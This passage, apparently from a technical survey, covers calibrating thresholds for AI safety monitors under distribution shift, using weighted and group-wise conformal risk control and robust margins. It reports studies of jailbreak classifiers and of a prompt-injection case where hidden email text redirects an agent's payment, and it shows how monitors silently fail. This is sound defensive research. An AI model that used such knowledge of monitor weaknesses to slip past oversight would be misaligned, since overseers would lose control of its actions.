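Suppose the calibration set has 900 harmless chats and 100 harmless coding tasks. At the old threshold, 0.5% of the chats and 6% of the coding tasks set off an alarm, which is 4.5 and 6 alarms on average. Each chat has a weight of 1/3 and each coding task a weight of 7, so the weighted alarm counts are 1.5 and 42. The weights of all 1,000 cases add up to 1,000, so the weighted false-alarm rate is 43.5/1,000, or 4.35%. This is the false-alarm rate in deployment, which the operator has found without labelling any new transcripts.

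Tibshirani and colleagues turned this idea into a conformal rule in 2019, for prediction sets. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, describe the version for conformal risk control, which keeps its guarantee on average if the weights are known exactly. For false alarms, the operator chooses the lowest threshold at which

(Σ *w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ + *w*₀) / (Σ *w*ᵢ + *w*₀) ≤ *α*

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of calibration case *i*, *L*ᵢ is 1 if that case sets off an alarm and 0 if not, and *w*₀ is the weight of the new case. If every weight is 1, this is the unweighted rule, (*A* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

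The proof differs from the unweighted one in a single step. Take all *n* + 1 cases without knowing which is the new one. When calibration matches deployment, each is equally likely to be new. Under covariate shift, the probability density of the whole collection with case *i* as the new one is

*w*ᵢ × *p*(*x*₀) × *p*(*x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ)

where *p* is the calibration density. Only the first factor depends on *i*, so case *i* is the new one with probability *w*ᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. A given coding task is therefore 21 times as likely to be the new case as a given chat. The rest of the proof is the same, with weighted shares of alarms in place of plain ones.

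Including *w*₀ makes the threshold depend on the case under review. With a 1% limit and a new coding task, the weighted alarms may add up to at most 10.07 (1% of 1,007). The new task counts for 7, which leaves 3.07, enough for nine chat alarms but too little for a coding alarm. For a new chat, the rule allows one coding alarm and eight chat alarms. An operator who wants a single threshold can use the largest possible *w*₀, here 7, because it gives the stricter threshold, which also meets the limit for chats.

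The new case's weight also limits how strict a guarantee can be. For a coding task, the left side is 7/1,007, or 0.70%, even with no alarms on the calibration cases. A 0.5% limit is therefore too strict for these data, although 199 unweighted cases would have been enough.

### How much data is left after weighting

Weighting makes a few cases carry most of the estimate, so the calibration set is worth less than its size suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

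*n*eff = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 5,000 (900 × 1/9 + 100 × 49). The effective sample size is 1,000²/5,000, or 200.

This is an approximation, since it treats all cases as equally variable. Here most of the alarms come from the heavily weighted coding tasks, and the standard error of the weighted rate is about 1.7 percentage points. About 150 labelled deployment cases would give the same standard error, and 1,000 would give 0.6 points.

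The loss matters more for a guarantee with stated confidence. The binomial calculation no longer applies, because a weighted alarm counts as 1/3 or 7 instead of 1. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways around this problem.

One method, rejection sampling, keeps each calibration case with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. In the example, it keeps every coding task and one chat in 21. About 143 cases remain, with the same mix of coding and chat as deployment, and the operator can treat them as an ordinary calibration set. But a 1% limit at 95% confidence needs 299 cases, so the operator would have to start with about 2,100 calibration cases.

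The other method, from Almeida and colleagues, keeps every case and replaces the binomial calculation with a betting test. To test a threshold, the operator starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each calibration case in turn that its weighted error will be below the limit. If the threshold's true error rate is above the limit, the bets lose on average, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the stake does reach 20, the operator can therefore certify with 95% confidence that the threshold's error rate is within the limit. The operator has to know the largest possible weight and make smaller bets when it is larger.

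Almeida and colleagues tested both methods, the betting test and rejection sampling, on fraud detection, with a 5% limit on false alarms at 95% confidence. They divided one dataset into three groups by credit risk, which they did in a way that guaranteed pure covariate shift. Without weights, the false-alarm rate reached about twice the limit in one group, and the threshold was stricter than necessary in the others. With weights, both methods kept to the limit apart from an excess of about 0.25 percentage points in one group, probably from errors in the weights. The betting test missed less fraud than rejection sampling in all three groups.

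Large weights are especially harmful when a stricter threshold can increase the error, as it can for the share of alarms that are false. Aldirawi and colleagues prove a bound for such errors in which the largest weight multiplies the main excess term. With 100 candidate thresholds and 10,000 cases, a maximum weight of 7 raises that term from 1.78 to about 12.5 percentage points.

### Estimating the weights

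When each transcript is tagged with a category such as "chat" or "coding", the operator can estimate the weights by counting. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that operates a mobile phone. A risk model scores each tap or keystroke before it happens, and conformal risk control sets the score above which the agent must not act on its own. Each action's weight is its app's share of deployment traffic divided by that app's share of the calibration data, so the operator can compute it from app names without safety labels.

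Weights based on each app's share of traffic correct only for changes in which apps people use. If people start making larger transfers in the same banking app, those weights stay the same.

For a finer correction, the operator can train a domain classifier, a model that guesses whether an input came from calibration or deployment. If *c*(*x*) is the probability it gives to deployment, then

*w*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) / (1 − *c*(*x*)) × (number of calibration inputs / number of deployment inputs)

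With equally large samples, a perfect domain classifier in the running example would give a coding task an 87.5% probability of coming from the new domain and a chat a 25% probability. The corresponding odds are 7 and 1/3, the same as the weights from counting.

Errors in the weights do the most harm when the false-alarm rate varies a lot between inputs. Lou and Luo prove that this part of the excess is at most the average absolute error of the weights multiplied by half the difference between the highest and lowest error rates. Suppose the operator believes that coding makes up 40% of deployment when it really makes up 70%. The average weight error is 0.6, and half the gap between the false-alarm rates of 6% and 0.5% is 2.75 points, so the bound is 1.65 points. The operator's actual error is exactly that large, because they estimate a false-alarm rate of 2.7% when it is really 4.35%. If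 both domains had the same false-alarm rate, wrong weights would do no harm.

Lou and Luo's result also requires the operator to estimate the weights on data separate from the calibration scores and the test cases. They found that a method that ignored the shift exceeded its limit more often as the calibration set grew, because the extra data made its estimates more precise for the wrong distribution.

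Operators often clip the weights, replacing any above a maximum with that maximum, so that a few cases don't dominate the estimate. Aldirawi and colleagues note that this reduces variance but generally adds bias. In the example, clipping the coding weight from 7 to 3 raises the effective sample size from 200 to 360. But the weighted calibration set is then half chat and half coding, which doesn't match the operator's traffic, and the estimated false-alarm rate falls to 3.25%.

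### When the weights collapse

Domain classifiers usually work on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent texts. With thousands of numbers per text and only a few hundred texts, a classifier can often separate the calibration and deployment samples perfectly, even if they overlap in every way that matters. It then assigns each calibration case almost no probability of belonging to deployment, so all the weights approach zero.

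*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with the exact rule. When the new case's weight is far larger than all the others together, the rule falls back on its safest setting. This preserves the guarantee, but the monitor never raises an alarm.

Leong found a less obvious failure in a version of the rule that clips the weights. After a shift warning, the software trained a domain classifier on embeddings of 768 to 4,096 dimensions, clipped the weights to between 0.1 and 10, and gave the new case a fixed weight of 1. It then produced a prediction set ("safe", "unsafe", both or neither) that was supposed to include the true label 90% of the time. The table shows how much the shift reduced this coverage without weights and how much the weighting restored, both in percentage points.

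| Classifier | Jailbreaks: lost / regained | Paraphrase: lost / regained | Suffixes: lost / regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 8.5 / 16.0 | 51.5 / 39.0 | 32.5 / 2.0 |
| Text-Moderation | 9.0 / 2.0 | 51.5 / 0.5 | none / 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 35.0 / 2.0 | 71.5 / 1.5 | 26.0 / 10.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 22.5 / 7.5 | 72.5 / 0.5 | 44.5 / 6.0 |

For every classifier except DeBERTa, all the calibration weights ended up at the minimum of 0.1. Equal weights cancel out, so the software appeared to correct for the shift but was effectively using unweighted data. Some of the small gains came only from the new case, whose fixed weight of 1 was ten times that of any calibration case.

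The effective sample size was no help in detecting the collapse. It was 300 out of 300 for the three collapsed classifiers, which would normally be ideal, and between 46 and 206 for DeBERTa, where the weights did vary. An operator should therefore also check how many weights sit at a clipping limit and whether the weighted calibration set resembles deployment. In the running example, coding should make up 70% of the weighted set, but it will still make up 10% if all the weights have collapsed to one value.

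Leong then reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On the jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong measured this recovery only on the jailbreaks. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and both models' weights collapsed with 128.

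A control experiment supports the explanation for Text-Moderation. Leong split harmless prompts at random into two groups, so there was no shift to detect. The domain classifier still sorted 94% of its training examples correctly, but its AUROC on held-out examples was 0.53, close to chance. Even without a shift, 30% of the weights fell to the floor. Testing the domain classifier on held-out inputs would expose this kind of overfitting. DeBERTa, which has equally large embeddings, showed no collapse in the same control, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole cause.

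The coverage figures are weaker evidence than the collapse. All the calibration cases were harmless and all the shifted ones were labelled "harmful", so the labels changed along with the inputs and the guarantee for covariate shift did not apply. The figures show that reducing the dimensions let the weights respond to the new traffic, but not that the resulting threshold would keep false alarms within a limit. After the reduction, the weights can also correct only for differences that remain in the 32 dimensions.

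### What the methods assume and guarantee

Lin and colleagues replace the new case's oversized weight with the largest calibration weight. They calibrated 16 language models on one subject of the MMLU question set and tested them on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. The target was for each model's list of candidate answers to include the right answer 90% of the time. Without weights, the median rate across subject pairs fell below 90% for several models. Weighting raised the median for every model and made serious shortfalls rarer, but it also made the lists slightly longer.

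Under their guarantee, the error can exceed the limit by at most a weighted sum of total variation distances. Each distance measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when the new case is swapped with one calibration case. The sum is small if cases with similar embeddings have similar scores, but the operator can't compute it without labels from the new domain.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that must answer at least a given share of new traffic, with at most a given share of its answers wrong. A monitor faces the same problem if it must let most outputs through and few of those may be bad. Liu and colleagues prove that if the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no valid procedure can be relied on to issue a certificate, however much data it has. Certification becomes possible if the operator divides the inputs into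 groups in advance and the weight is constant within each group.

Even then, the procedure rarely issues a certificate when it has to estimate the weights. In 1,024 synthetic settings, it issued a certificate in 583 with the true weights and in 8 with estimated ones. It never certified a system that broke either requirement. Treating estimated weights as exact led to statistically clear violations in 662 settings. On a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia to questions about news, the procedure certified nothing.

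| Method | What has to be true | What the operator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal risk control | Covariate shift, exact weights | Limit holds on average |
| Almeida and colleagues | Covariate shift, accurate weights, known maximum weight | Limit holds with stated confidence |
| Lin and colleagues | Similar embeddings go with similar scores | Limit plus an excess that can't be measured without labels |
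| Feng and colleagues | Exchangeable cases | Limit on average; clipped app weights as a practical adjustment |
| Liu and colleagues | Covariate shift, bounded weights, constant within groups fixed in advance | Both limits with stated confidence, or a refusal |

CORA limits the joint error rate, which is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful and that the agent carries out on its own. If the system holds back half of all actions, a joint rate of 1% means that 2% of the actions the agent carries out are harmful. A 1% budget therefore doesn't ensure that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, although Feng and colleagues describe it that way.

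For most monitors, counting traffic in a few known domains is safer than using a domain classifier. Counting corrects less than a classifier can, but the operator can check every weight by hand.

### When only the prevalence has changed

A pure prevalence shift leaves the false-alarm rate and the miss rate unchanged, so a threshold set to limit either rate needs no correction. Weighting the calibration data as if for covariate shift can make the threshold worse.

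Suppose that 1% of harmless requests and all misbehaving requests mention passwords, and that the monitor flags every request that does, so its false-alarm rate is 1%. If misbehaviour then rises from 1% to 10% of traffic, the share of requests that mention passwords rises from 1.99% to 10.9%. A domain classifier would give these requests a weight of about 5.5 and all others about 0.9. Applying those weights to the harmless calibration cases gives an estimated false-alarm rate of 5.7%, although the true rate is still 1%. An operator who relied on that estimate would raise the threshold even though misbehaviour had become ten times as common.

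The correct weight for every harmless case here is 1, because harmless requests look the same as before. Under covariate shift, a change in the inputs may also change the share of cases that are harmless, and Almeida and colleagues show that the weights for harmless cases then need an extra constant factor. This factor cancels in the weighted conformal rule because it multiplies every weight in both the numerator and the denominator. It doesn't cancel in their betting test, which doesn't divide by the sum of the weights. They therefore use labelled cases of both classes and count each misbehaving case as an error of exactly *α*, so that it counts neither for nor against the threshold.

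If prevalence is the only thing that has changed, the operator can estimate it from the overall alarm rate. With alarm rate *a*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*,

*π* = (*a* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

For a monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, an alarm rate of 4.95% implies a prevalence of 5%. The operator can use this prevalence to update a joint error rate or forecast how many alarms will be genuine.

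The formula's prevalence estimate is badly wrong if something other than a change in prevalence caused the alarm rate to rise. In the running example, the alarm rate on harmless traffic rises from 1.05% to 4.35% because programmers arrive. With 80% detection, the formula would estimate prevalence at 4.2% even if there were no misbehaviour. The formula is also of little use when misbehaviour is very rare. A rise from 100 to 1,000 cases in a million changes the alarm rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, which a small error in *f* would hide.

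### What unlabelled traffic can't show

Weighting assumes that an input of a given kind still gets the same score and deserves the same label as in calibration. Nothing in the unlabelled traffic can confirm the part about labels. Suppose that 10% of an agent's tasks delete files and that the monitor flags exactly those:

- World A: the users authorised every deletion, so all the alarms are false and the false-alarm rate is 10%.
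- World B: nobody authorised any of them, so all the alarms are genuine and the false-alarm rate is 0%.

The monitor receives the same inputs and produces the same scores in both worlds, so any method that uses only unlabelled traffic must choose the same threshold in both. Keeping the old threshold breaks the 1% limit on false alarms in world A, and raising it above the deletions' scores misses all the misbehaviour in world B. At most one of the worlds can match the calibration data, and finding out which requires labelled cases from deployment.

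Lou and Luo's bound contains a separate term for this kind of change, which they state can't be estimated from unlabelled data. Almeida and colleagues encountered such a change in a set of images in six styles, such as photographs and sketches, where the relation between image and label apparently differed from style to style. Weighting kept the error within the limit in only two of the styles. In the other four, it brought the error closer to the limit, but the error still exceeded it.

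If a model update has changed the scores but not the labels, the operator may be able to run the stored calibration prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold from the new scores, which is easier than weighting. This works for a monitor that scores users' prompts, but it is less reliable for one that scores an agent's actions, because the updated agent may no longer act as it does in the stored transcripts.

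Cases absent from calibration can't be weighted, because their weight would be their share of deployment traffic divided by zero. Suppose 5% of harmless deployment traffic is web browsing, which calibration didn't cover, and the weighted false-alarm rate on the rest is 1%. The rate on browsing could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate is between 0.95% and 5.95%, but a domain classifier with clipped weights would still produce a single number.

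## Using separate thresholds and safety margins for different domains

Importance weighting uses a single threshold for all traffic and requires calibration cases of every kind that appears in deployment. An operator who can tell the domains apart can more simply set a separate threshold for each. For a domain missing from the calibration data, the operator must either treat earlier domains as a sample of those that may appear later or add a safety margin for a shift of a specified size.

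### One threshold per known domain

Group-wise calibration, also called Mondrian calibration, splits the calibration cases by domain and applies the ordinary rule to each part. The guarantee then needs exchangeability only within each domain. For example, new coding tasks have to resemble earlier coding tasks, but the share of coding in the traffic can change without breaking the guarantee.

In the running example, with 900 harmless chats and 100 harmless coding tasks, a 1% limit allows eight alarms among the chats and none among the coding tasks. The old threshold produced an average of 4.5 alarms among the chats and 6 among the coding tasks. The new threshold is therefore lower for chat and higher for coding, and the monitor catches more misbehaviour in chat and less in coding.

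A limit on the overall rate is much weaker. If domain *g* supplies a share *p*g of the harmless cases and has a false-alarm rate *r*g, then *p*g*r*g is one of the terms that add up to the overall rate. None of the terms is negative, so an overall limit of *α* implies only that

*r*g ≤ *α* / *p*g

If all the false alarms fall in one domain, the false alarm rate there can be as high as the overall limit divided by that domain's share of cases. A 1% overall limit permits a rate of 10% in a domain that supplies a tenth of the cases, and any rate in a domain that supplies 1% or less.

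### Separate thresholds for the parts of a tool call

Thresholds can also vary by the arguments of an agent's tool calls, not just by the kind of traffic. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) set separate thresholds for arguments such as the account to pay or the text of an email. In their example, an agent has to pay an invoice and reads an email in which hidden text redirects the payment. Untrusted text may reasonably influence the body of an email, but it should never determine which account gets paid.

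Each argument has a role, such as "target" (where an action is directed), "credential", "command" or "content". An argument's suspicion score is its similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request. A miss is an argument that untrusted text changed against the user's intent without triggering an alarm. For each role, the method applies conformal risk control with a separate budget for misses, measured as a share of all the role's calibration arguments, attacked or not.

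The budget therefore limits a joint error rate, the share of all target arguments that are both attacked and missed. Attackers had tampered with 85% to 94% of the target arguments in the test data, so the joint rate was close to the miss rate. In ordinary traffic, with few attacks, the same budget would allow a much higher miss rate. Calibrating only on attacked arguments limits the miss rate directly.

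Targets made up about 12% of all arguments, so a 1% overall error budget permits misses in about 8% of them (1%/0.12). Rahman and colleagues also show that an operator who sees only overall error rates can't fix this without a much stricter overall limit. Two sets of traffic could have the same scores and the same overall error rate, with all the misses in message texts in one set and in payment accounts in the other. The operator would choose the same threshold for both. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% for targets, they would have to hold the overall rate to 0.12%, even if nobody ever attacked a target.

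The main test used recorded runs of six models from 2024 and 2025 on AgentDojo. The table compares a 10% budget for whole tool calls, one fixed threshold for all arguments, and separate thresholds with a 1% budget for targets. "Tasks completed" assumes that the system rejects any call with a flagged argument.

| Model | Target misses, whole-call budget | Target misses, one fixed threshold | Tasks completed, one fixed threshold | Tasks completed, separate thresholds |
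|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 1.3% | 25.7% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.0% | 0.0% | 34.7% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.4% | 3.6% | 26.4% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 2.3% | 30.6% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.7% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.1% | 9.9% |

The separate thresholds missed no violated targets for any of the six models, although samples of this size can't rule out a true miss rate of up to 2.1%. The whole-call column exaggerates the contrast because its budget was looser. In a fairer comparison, where every method had the same 1% budget for missed targets, four ways of choosing a single threshold each exceeded it on at least one model, by up to 20 percentage points. Some of these gave extra weight to rare or risky arguments. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the monitor met a 10% whole-call budget, with misses in 2.9% of all arguments,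 but it missed every attacked target.

Separate thresholds improved safety but reduced task completion. Averaged over the six models, the agents completed 9.9% of tasks with separate thresholds and 27.2% with one fixed threshold. Restoring a flagged argument to a trusted value, instead of rejecting the whole call, narrowed the gap, with completion rates of 25.2% for separate thresholds and 32.3% for the fixed one. Separate thresholds also flagged 30.6% of harmless arguments, compared with 6.6% for the fixed threshold. These figures come from replayed recordings, in which an agent can't look for another way to finish after a block.

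Setting a separate threshold for each role helped more than the conformal correction did. When Rahman and colleagues froze the thresholds and changed the attacks or the model, the separate thresholds stayed within a 2% budget in all eight new conditions, with or without the correction. A single conformal threshold stayed within it 57.5% of the time. After recalibration on the new data, the correction raised compliance with the budget from 89.4% to 97.5%.

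Setting a separate threshold for each domain doesn't make a weak score useful. When the attacker's text no longer appeared word for word in the material the agent read, the AUROC for targets fell to 0.39. Recalibration kept misses at 0.04%, but only by flagging 84% of harmless arguments.

The operator also has to assign each case to the right group. With 10% of the role labels wrong, the miss rate for targets was 1.9%, and with 30% wrong it was 4.5%.

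### The cost in calibration cases

Rahman and colleagues use an exact binomial bound for each group, with a Bonferroni correction so that all the limits hold at once. They also tried giving some groups a larger share of the allowed error probability, but this did no better than an equal split.

The table gives the smallest samples that can support a 1% limit in every domain with 95% confidence overall.

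| Domains | Confidence needed in each | Harmless cases per domain | Harmless cases in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 299 | 299 |
| 5 | 99% | 459 | 2,295 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 528 | 5,280 |
| 20 | 99.75% | 597 | 11,940 |

Going from one domain to twenty only doubles the number of cases each domain needs, so most of the extra data collection comes from needing twenty separate samples.

Some groups will never have enough cases to set their own threshold. In the tool-call study, the credential role had between 0 and 22 calibration arguments in each split of the data, but a 1% limit needs at least 99, even if it only has to hold on average. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands, which gave a large enough sample for every model. They observed no misses among the credentials, but the certificate applies only to the pool as a whole and doesn't guarantee a 1% limit for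 credentials alone.

The *α*/*p* bound also applies within a pool. For GPT-4o, roughly 15 of about 500 pooled arguments, or 3%, were credential arguments. A 1% limit on the pool's miss rate could therefore still hold even if the monitor missed a third of them. Even across all six models, there were only about 91 credential arguments, enough to support a limit of about 3% at 95% confidence.

*Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé, 2026) offers a compromise for small groups. Its method limits a weighted average of the groups' error rates, using weights the operator chooses instead of each group's share of the data. With ten equally weighted domains, a 1% limit on this average means that no domain's error rate can exceed 10%, however rare the domain is. An ordinary 1% overall limit would allow a domain with 1% of the traffic to have a 100% error rate. The method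 counts each error in a rare group many times over, and Combes and colleagues found it highly conservative in tests on image labelling.

### A domain that nobody has calibrated

Suppose the operator has calibrated *K* domains and a new one appears. Let *T*k be the lowest threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate in domain *k* within 1%. If the *K* + 1 domains are exchangeable, the new domain's threshold is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking, so

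P(*T*new > the largest of *T*₁, …, *T*K) ≤ 1 / (*K* + 1)

An operator who applies the largest threshold from *K* earlier domains to the new domain therefore stays within the limit there with probability at least *K*/(*K* + 1). That probability is at least 95% with 19 earlier domains and at least 99% with 99. With 39 earlier domains, the second-largest threshold is enough for 95%, because the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 2/40, or 5%.

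More transcripts can't make up for missing domains. A million transcripts from five domains still give only a 5/6 (83%) probability that the false-alarm rate in a new domain will stay within its target. In the remaining cases, the argument doesn't limit the false-alarm rate, which could be 2% or 90%.

The 95% is also an average over the sets of 19 domains the operator might have had. If the domains are independent draws from one source, there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that more than 5% of future domains need a higher threshold than the largest of these 19. An operator who expects to add many domains may want 95% confidence that at most 5% of them will need a higher threshold. That takes 59 domains, by the same binomial calculation that gives 59 cases for a 5% error rate.

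Exchangeability is a less plausible assumption for domains than for transcripts. The 20 regulatory domains that Sadhu and colleagues tested are plausibly exchangeable, since they are variations on one task. But if a company adds an autonomous coding agent to a family of chat products, the agent's domain does not come from the same source as the chat domains. The agent's tasks are much longer, for example.

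*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) turns the ranking argument into a rule for finite samples. The operator finds the threshold that each earlier domain's sample requires, sorts these thresholds, and picks one high enough in the list for the desired confidence. With 19 earlier domains, picking the largest guarantees with 95% probability that at most 1% of the harmless cases in the new domain's sample raise an alarm. The guarantee doesn't require cases within a domain to be independent, which is useful when many transcripts come from the same users.

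In one test, Duchi and colleagues predicted dopamine levels from electrode readings and treated each electrode as a domain. With data from only five electrodes, any confidence level above about 67% produced a prediction interval that covered the whole possible range. The equivalent for a monitor is a threshold that no score can exceed.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, give a guarantee on average instead. They assume hierarchical exchangeability, meaning that the domains are exchangeable with each other and so are the cases within each domain. If *f*k is the share of domain *k*'s harmless calibration cases that score above a threshold, their rule amounts to choosing the lowest threshold at which

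(*f*₁ + … + *f*K + 1) / (*K* + 1) ≤ *α*

Every domain counts equally, whatever the size of its sample. The added 1 stands for a new domain in which every harmless case raises an alarm. A 1% limit therefore needs at least 99 domains, compared with 19 for the two-level guarantee. The two-level guarantee needs fewer because it does not limit the new domain's false alarm rate in the 5% of cases where it fails, while an average includes those cases.

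### When the earlier thresholds are estimates

The argument with 1/(*K* + 1) uses each domain's true threshold, but the operator has only estimates from samples. Duchi and colleagues avoid this problem by giving a guarantee about a sample from the new domain, assuming that its size is generated in the same way as the earlier sample sizes. An operator who wants to limit the long-run rate has to allow for estimation error separately.

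The allowance is small, because only one estimate has to be right. Suppose the operator certifies each domain's threshold so that it is too low with probability at most *δ*. If the estimate for the domain with the highest true threshold isn't too low, the largest estimate is at least as high as every true threshold among the earlier domains. The total chance of failure is then at most

1 / (*K* + 1) + *δ*

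Suppose a monitor is deployed in a new domain using the highest threshold from 24 calibration domains, where each threshold has 99% confidence of keeping the false alarm rate at or below 1%. If the new domain comes from the same population as the other 24, there is a 1 in 25 (4%) chance that it needs a higher threshold than any of them. There is also up to a 1% chance that the highest threshold needed among the 24 was estimated too low. The chance that the new domain exceeds the 1% limit is therefore at most 5%. Each calibration domain needs at least 459 harmless cases, or 11,016 in all. No Bonferroni correction is necessary, because errors in the other 23 estimates can only raise the highest threshold.

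An older method by Dunn and colleagues also splits its error budget equally between errors within domains and errors across domains, and limits the chance of an error on a single new case. Lee and colleagues found it very cautious for that purpose. In a simulation with an allowed error rate of 20%, its error rate was 3.7%, compared with 18.7% for their own rule.

### Using the first labelled cases from the new domain

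The largest threshold from earlier domains often comes from one unusual domain, and it is then applied to every new domain. Duchi and colleagues reduce this problem by using a few labelled cases from the new domain. They draw a small sample of the same size from each domain and use a high percentile of each sample as that domain's scale. They then divide each earlier threshold by its domain's scale, sort the ratios, choose one, and multiply it by the new domain's scale to set the new threshold.

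Suppose the 95th percentile of harmless scores in a small sample from the new domain is 40, and no earlier domain needed a threshold above 1.5 times its own 95th percentile. The new threshold is then 60, even if one unusual earlier domain needed a threshold of 90. The ratios are still exchangeable because the operator treats every domain alike. Ratios make sense only for scores with a meaningful zero.

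*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the average guarantee to the same situation. The method uses about half of the early cases to adjust the score to the new domain and adds the rest to the calibration data. The correct weights for these added cases depend on how many cases the new domain will eventually supply. That number isn't known yet, so the method uses the size of a randomly chosen earlier domain instead and leaves that domain out of the calibration.

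### Margins for the worst case

An operator with only a few domains can instead assume that deployment lies within some distance of calibration and prepare for the worst distribution in that range. The simplest margin uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "A harmless case raises an alarm" is an event, so

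deployment false-alarm rate ≤ *α* + total variation distance

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) states this bound for email filters calibrated on harmless messages, and Rahman and colleagues state it for a single role. The bound holds for any kind of shift, as long as the distance is right.

In the running example, coding grows from 10% to 70% of harmless traffic, so the distance is 0.6 and the bound on the false-alarm rate is about 61%, while the true rate is 4.35%. The bound is loose because it allows for the possibility that chat never raises a false alarm and every harmless coding task does. The actual rise is the distance multiplied by the gap between the two domains' false-alarm rates, which is 0.6 × 5.5 = 3.3 percentage points.

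Measured distances are often too large for the bound to be useful. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) calibrated a screening system to miss at most 5% of the cases it should flag, then tested it on ten groups left out of calibration. The distances between calibration and test scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.44, which gave ceilings of 24.3% to 49.4% on the miss rate, but the system missed no cases in any group. For the largest group, which had 29 cases to flag, the ceiling from the distance was 24.3%, while a binomial bound from the zero misses was 9.8%. Labelled cases from a new domain are therefore usually more useful for counting errors than for measuring a distance.

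Rahman and colleagues found a similar gap when they gradually added noise to their scores. One role's frozen threshold went over its 2% budget only when the distance reached about 0.41. At that distance, the bound would have allowed up to 43%.

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, shrink the margin by giving less weight to calibration cases that resemble deployment less. The operator fixes a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each case in advance and applies the same weighted rule as for covariate shift, with a weight of 1 for the new case. The expected error is then at most

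*α* + Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / (Σ *w*ᵢ + 1)

where *d*ᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of cases and the same sequence with case *i* and the new case swapped. If the data are exchangeable, every *d*ᵢ is zero and the ordinary guarantee returns.

Giving old cases less weight reduces the margin but leaves less data for setting the threshold. Suppose 900 old cases have a distance of 0.2 and 100 recent ones have a distance of 0.02. With equal weights, the margin is 18.2 percentage points. Giving the old cases no weight reduces it to 2.0 points, but with only 100 cases left, a 1% limit allows no alarms on the calibration cases.

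Farinhas and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated sequence that changed abruptly twice, with a 20% limit on missed labels. The unweighted rule missed 24.6% on average. Reducing each case's weight by 1% for every step into the past lowered the average to 19.6%. This is evidence that recent cases make better calibration data, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold, because the distances between past and current data distributions are usually unknown. The method also needed a steady supply of fresh labels.

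### A tighter margin for small shifts

Total variation distance does not limit how much more common a rare kind of case can become. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses *f*-divergences, which do limit this. One of them, the chi-squared divergence *D*, is the average of (*w* − 1)² over the calibration distribution, where *w* is a case's importance weight. The method protects against every distribution within a chosen divergence of the calibration data, a set called a divergence ball.

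The worst case is easy to find because only two outcomes matter, alarm and no alarm. Moving the false-alarm rate from *q* to *r* requires a divergence of at least (*r* − *q*)²/(*q*(1 − *q*)). Setting this equal to *D* and solving for *r* gives

worst false-alarm rate = *q* + √(*D* × *q*(1 − *q*))

The margin shrinks as *q* does, so a stricter threshold also has a smaller margin. The table shows both bounds for three sizes of shift, using the old threshold from the running example, where *q* is 1.05%.

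| Coding share in deployment | True false-alarm rate | Chi-squared bound | Total variation bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.16% | 1.73% | 3.05% |
| 30% | 2.15% | 7.85% | 21.05% |
| 70% | 4.35% | 21.4% | 61.05% |

For the smallest shift, an operator using the chi-squared margin can guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 1% by calibrating to 0.52%. The total variation margin can't give that guarantee, because it is two percentage points and the limit is only one. For the largest shift, the chi-squared margin requires a calibration rate of about one in 40,000, and certifying that at 95% confidence would take about 120,000 harmless cases, while a separate threshold for coding needs a few hundred.

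The operator still has to choose *D*. Cauchois and colleagues search the calibration data for large subsets with unusually high scores and set the size of the ball so that the limit holds in most of them. They describe this as a heuristic, since future traffic may shift in a direction absent from the calibration data. If a new domain's scores fall where no calibration score did, its chi-squared divergence from the calibration data is infinite, so no ball of finite size includes it.

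*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) objects that the ball does not distinguish a change in inputs from a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, and proposes a finer, less wasteful method. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead limits how far the scores may move and converts that limit into an amount to add to the threshold. This suits a model update that shifts all scores slightly. Here too, the size of the shift has to come from prior knowledge or extra validation data.

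### Choosing among the three

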